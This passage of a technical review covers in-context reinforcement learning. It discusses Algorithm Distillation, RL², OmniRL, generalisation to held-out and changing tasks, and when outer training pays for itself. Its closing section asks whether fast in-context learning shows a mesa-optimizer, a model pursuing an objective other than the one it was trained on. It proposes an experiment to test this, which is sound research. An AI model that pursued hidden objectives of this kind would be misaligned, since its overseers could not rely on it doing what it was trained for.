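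On the training tasks in four of the ten domains, the model played at nearly the demonstrator's level from the first episode, with hardly any record to learn from. Polubarov and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior, meaning that the model had already learned roughly what to do and the context only helped it adjust. The model also has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share a format of observations and actions. It therefore can't be applied to tasks from an entirely new domain, which they list as a limitation.

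*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty for a different approach, in which the agent compresses its experience of a task into a vector. Its method raised success rates on the unseen kinds of task in ML10 and ML45, but those tasks remained hard for every method compared. Training in more varied environments helped.

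ML45 may be too hard for failures on it to count against these models. Polubarov and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that adapting to its test tasks is unrealistic without extra information. Forty-five kinds of manipulation may not be enough to learn the range of goals that rewards can specify. If so, the training tasks were too narrow, and the failures don't show how well models trained on a wider range would do.

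### Randomly generated worlds

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues consider the lack of large task collections a major obstacle. They built a generator, AnyMDP, that produces tasks with a finite number of states and random transitions and rewards. It minimizes the structure that tasks share, so a model has few regularities to exploit and has to learn what the actions do.

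The distinction between the two readings also appears on their project page for *OmniRL*, the model they trained on these worlds. They argue that without many tasks and long sequences, meta-learning tends to fall into "task recognition", in which the model memorises its training environments and activates the skill that fits the one it recognises. To make training on so many tasks efficient, they use their own method, decoupled policy distillation. In a presentation of the work, however, they describe distillation in the style of Laskin and colleagues as ineffective for scaling up in-context reinforcement learning, and RL² as effective. On the odd-and-even bandit, distillation was effective and RL² was not, but there the model only had to copy a simple, general algorithm that people had already designed.

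Randomly generated worlds still form one family of tasks, though a much larger one. *ICR-RL* (2025) points out that OmniRL works only in discrete environments and depends on massive pre-training on reinforcement learning data. It proposes instead to turn reinforcement learning into a regression problem and give it to TabPFN, an existing model that predicts numbers from example rows in a table and has never been trained on reinforcement learning. If this approach works across many tasks, an in-context learner could get its ability to generalise from much broader training than any collection of grid rooms.

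The closest test to the one requested in the LessWrong post uses a language model. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training the model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, over several episodes at a time, and evaluating it on others such as Mastermind and Maze. The games differ in their rules, observations and best strategies, so one fixed strategy wouldn't work for all of them. But the model has probably read about Mastermind, so a good score alone wouldn't show that the outer training helped. That would require a comparison with the same model before the outer training, and even then the training might only have taught it to use what it had read.

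### Tasks that change midway

A model may do well on held-out tasks and still be unable to cope when a task changes under it. Run and Ding argue that average return and held-out tasks are therefore not enough to establish adaptation. They define the value of one item $c$ in the context as

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb E\left[Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t\setminus\{c\})\right]$$

which is how much more reward the agent can expect with that item in its context than without it. Suppose a Dark Room agent has found the goal in the top left corner. The record of that success has a high value, because it leads the agent back there. If the goal then moves to the bottom right, the same record has a negative value, because it keeps sending the agent to an empty corner.

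In an ordinary Algorithm Distillation model's training data, a square that once gave a reward always gives one again. A context in which the top left corner gives a reward and later stops giving one has zero probability under every training task, so Ma and colleagues' formula doesn't determine what the model should do.

The model's limited context might happen to solve this problem. If the context holds four episodes, the old success drops out after about four fruitless visits, and the model would start searching again as if the room were new. A model with a longer memory wouldn't have this advantage. A3C would unlearn the old goal slowly, but it needs no special training to do so because it keeps updating its weights on whatever happens.

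A much smaller change can also hurt performance. In the bandit with a delay, Ma and colleagues' ordinary long-context model did much worse when the delay was longer than in training, even though the tasks themselves were the same. Run and Ding mention early work on lifelong and continual in-context reinforcement learning but find no common standard for reporting it. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change, how much outdated context harms it, and whether it can reuse old experience when an earlier situation returns.

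### When the outer training pays for itself

The speed comparisons leave out the environment steps that produced the training data. In Laskin and colleagues' experiment with one-actor A3C, this took 2,048 tasks × 2,000 episodes × 50 steps = 204.8 million steps. Subsampling doesn't reduce this number, since A3C still had to play the episodes that the researchers later dropped.

Suppose the model needs 200 episodes on a new task where A3C needs 2,000. This tenfold reduction is an assumption based on the subsampling rate, because the paper shows the gain only as a curve. Each new task would then take 1,800 fewer episodes, or 90,000 fewer steps, and the total reduction would equal the steps used for training after about 2,276 new tasks. The domain has 6,561 tasks, of which 4,513 were not used for training.

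More generally, if the source algorithm ran equally long on each of $N$ training tasks and the model is $k$ times as fast, the number of new tasks needed to break even is

$$n=\frac{N}{1-1/k}$$

| Speed-up on new tasks | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4,096 |
| 5 times | 2,560 |
| 10 times | 2,276 |
| 20 times | 2,156 |
| No steps needed at all | 2,048 |

Above a speed-up of about five, the number of new tasks needed to make up for the outer training depends mainly on the number of training tasks, rather than the exact speed-up. If 1,212 training tasks were enough here too, as they were in the experiment on task numbers, a tenfold speed-up would make up for the outer training after about 1,347 new tasks.

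This assumes that nobody needed solutions to the training tasks. Solving all 6,561 tasks with A3C alone would take 656.1 million steps. Training on 2,048 of them and using the model for the rest would take about 250 million, or 62% fewer. The model's final performance would be slightly lower, and this count leaves out the computation for training the transformer.

Other methods do worse by this measure. RL² trained for a billion steps. Running A3C separately on every Key-to-Door task, at 100,000 steps per task, would have taken fewer. Training the Decision-Pretrained Transformer with PPO labels took 8 million steps in 80 rooms. If the model learns a new room in 4,000 steps and PPO needs 100,000, the model must learn 84 new rooms to save as many steps as its training took, but only 20 are left.

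However, a developer might train the model in a cheap simulator and then use it on a real robot, where each step can cost far more. If one real step cost as much as a thousand simulated ones, the tenfold speed-up would recover the cost of the 204.8 million training steps after three new tasks. This saving depends on whether what the model learned in the simulator carries over to the robot, which is the kind of transfer that these models have shown least.

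Wider families of tasks also need more data. The training data for *Vintix II* contain 709.7 million steps, about 3.4 million per task, not counting the steps used to train the demonstrators. Polubarov and colleagues note that this is less than one step per parameter, whereas studies of language models recommend around 20 tokens per parameter. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to steps, but if it does, a model of this size would need about 18.6 billion of them, 26 times as many as it had.

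### Is the inner learner stronger than its outer training?

In the Key-to-Door example, the learner inside the transformer needs 10,000 steps for a new task, while A3C needs 100,000. But it starts with what the outer training extracted from 204.8 million steps of A3C's experience, and A3C starts with nothing. The learner is sometimes described as stronger than the process that created it, but the difference in steps doesn't by itself show this.

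The comparison shows that the model learns new tasks in the family faster, which is useful to anyone with many of them to solve. It doesn't show that the inner learner could replace the outer training, which had to learn without prior knowledge how Key-to-Door tasks work. The model has only had to solve tasks whose rules it had already learned. There is also no evidence here that it could replace A3C on a different kind of task. The best evidence of generality is the bandit, where the model came close to its source but didn't surpass it.

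### Speed and goal pursuit

The LessWrong post was partly a response to people who saw Algorithm Distillation as strong evidence of a *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Fast learning within one family of tasks is weak evidence for such a search, because a rule for returning to rewarded squares produces the same learning curve.

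The training loss requires the model only to imitate the source algorithm, not to seek reward. If the source algorithm had learned to avoid the goal, the same loss would have produced a model that avoids it too. So the model's apparent goal comes from the algorithm it copies. The model could still be pursuing a goal, since an accurate copy of an agent that pursues reward would also pursue it.

RL² gives more reason to expect goal pursuit, because its outer training maximises reward directly. Yet RL² was the method that failed to find the good arms when they changed sides. Training for reward had apparently produced behaviour that earned reward in the training mix, and RL² continued that behaviour when it stopped earning reward. The planning version of Algorithm Distillation does search for reward, but its developers wrote the beam search by hand, so it isn't evidence that training produces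 such a search.

Laskin and colleagues' attention maps show that their model draws on several earlier episodes when it chooses an action, but a model that had only learned to return to rewarded squares would also need to do this. A Dark Room with a reward of 1 on one square and 3 on another would better distinguish that rule from a general pursuit of reward, because each training task had only one rewarded square, always worth 1. Once both squares are in the context, an agent that pursues reward in general should settle on the one worth 3, whereas the rule gives no reason to prefer it.
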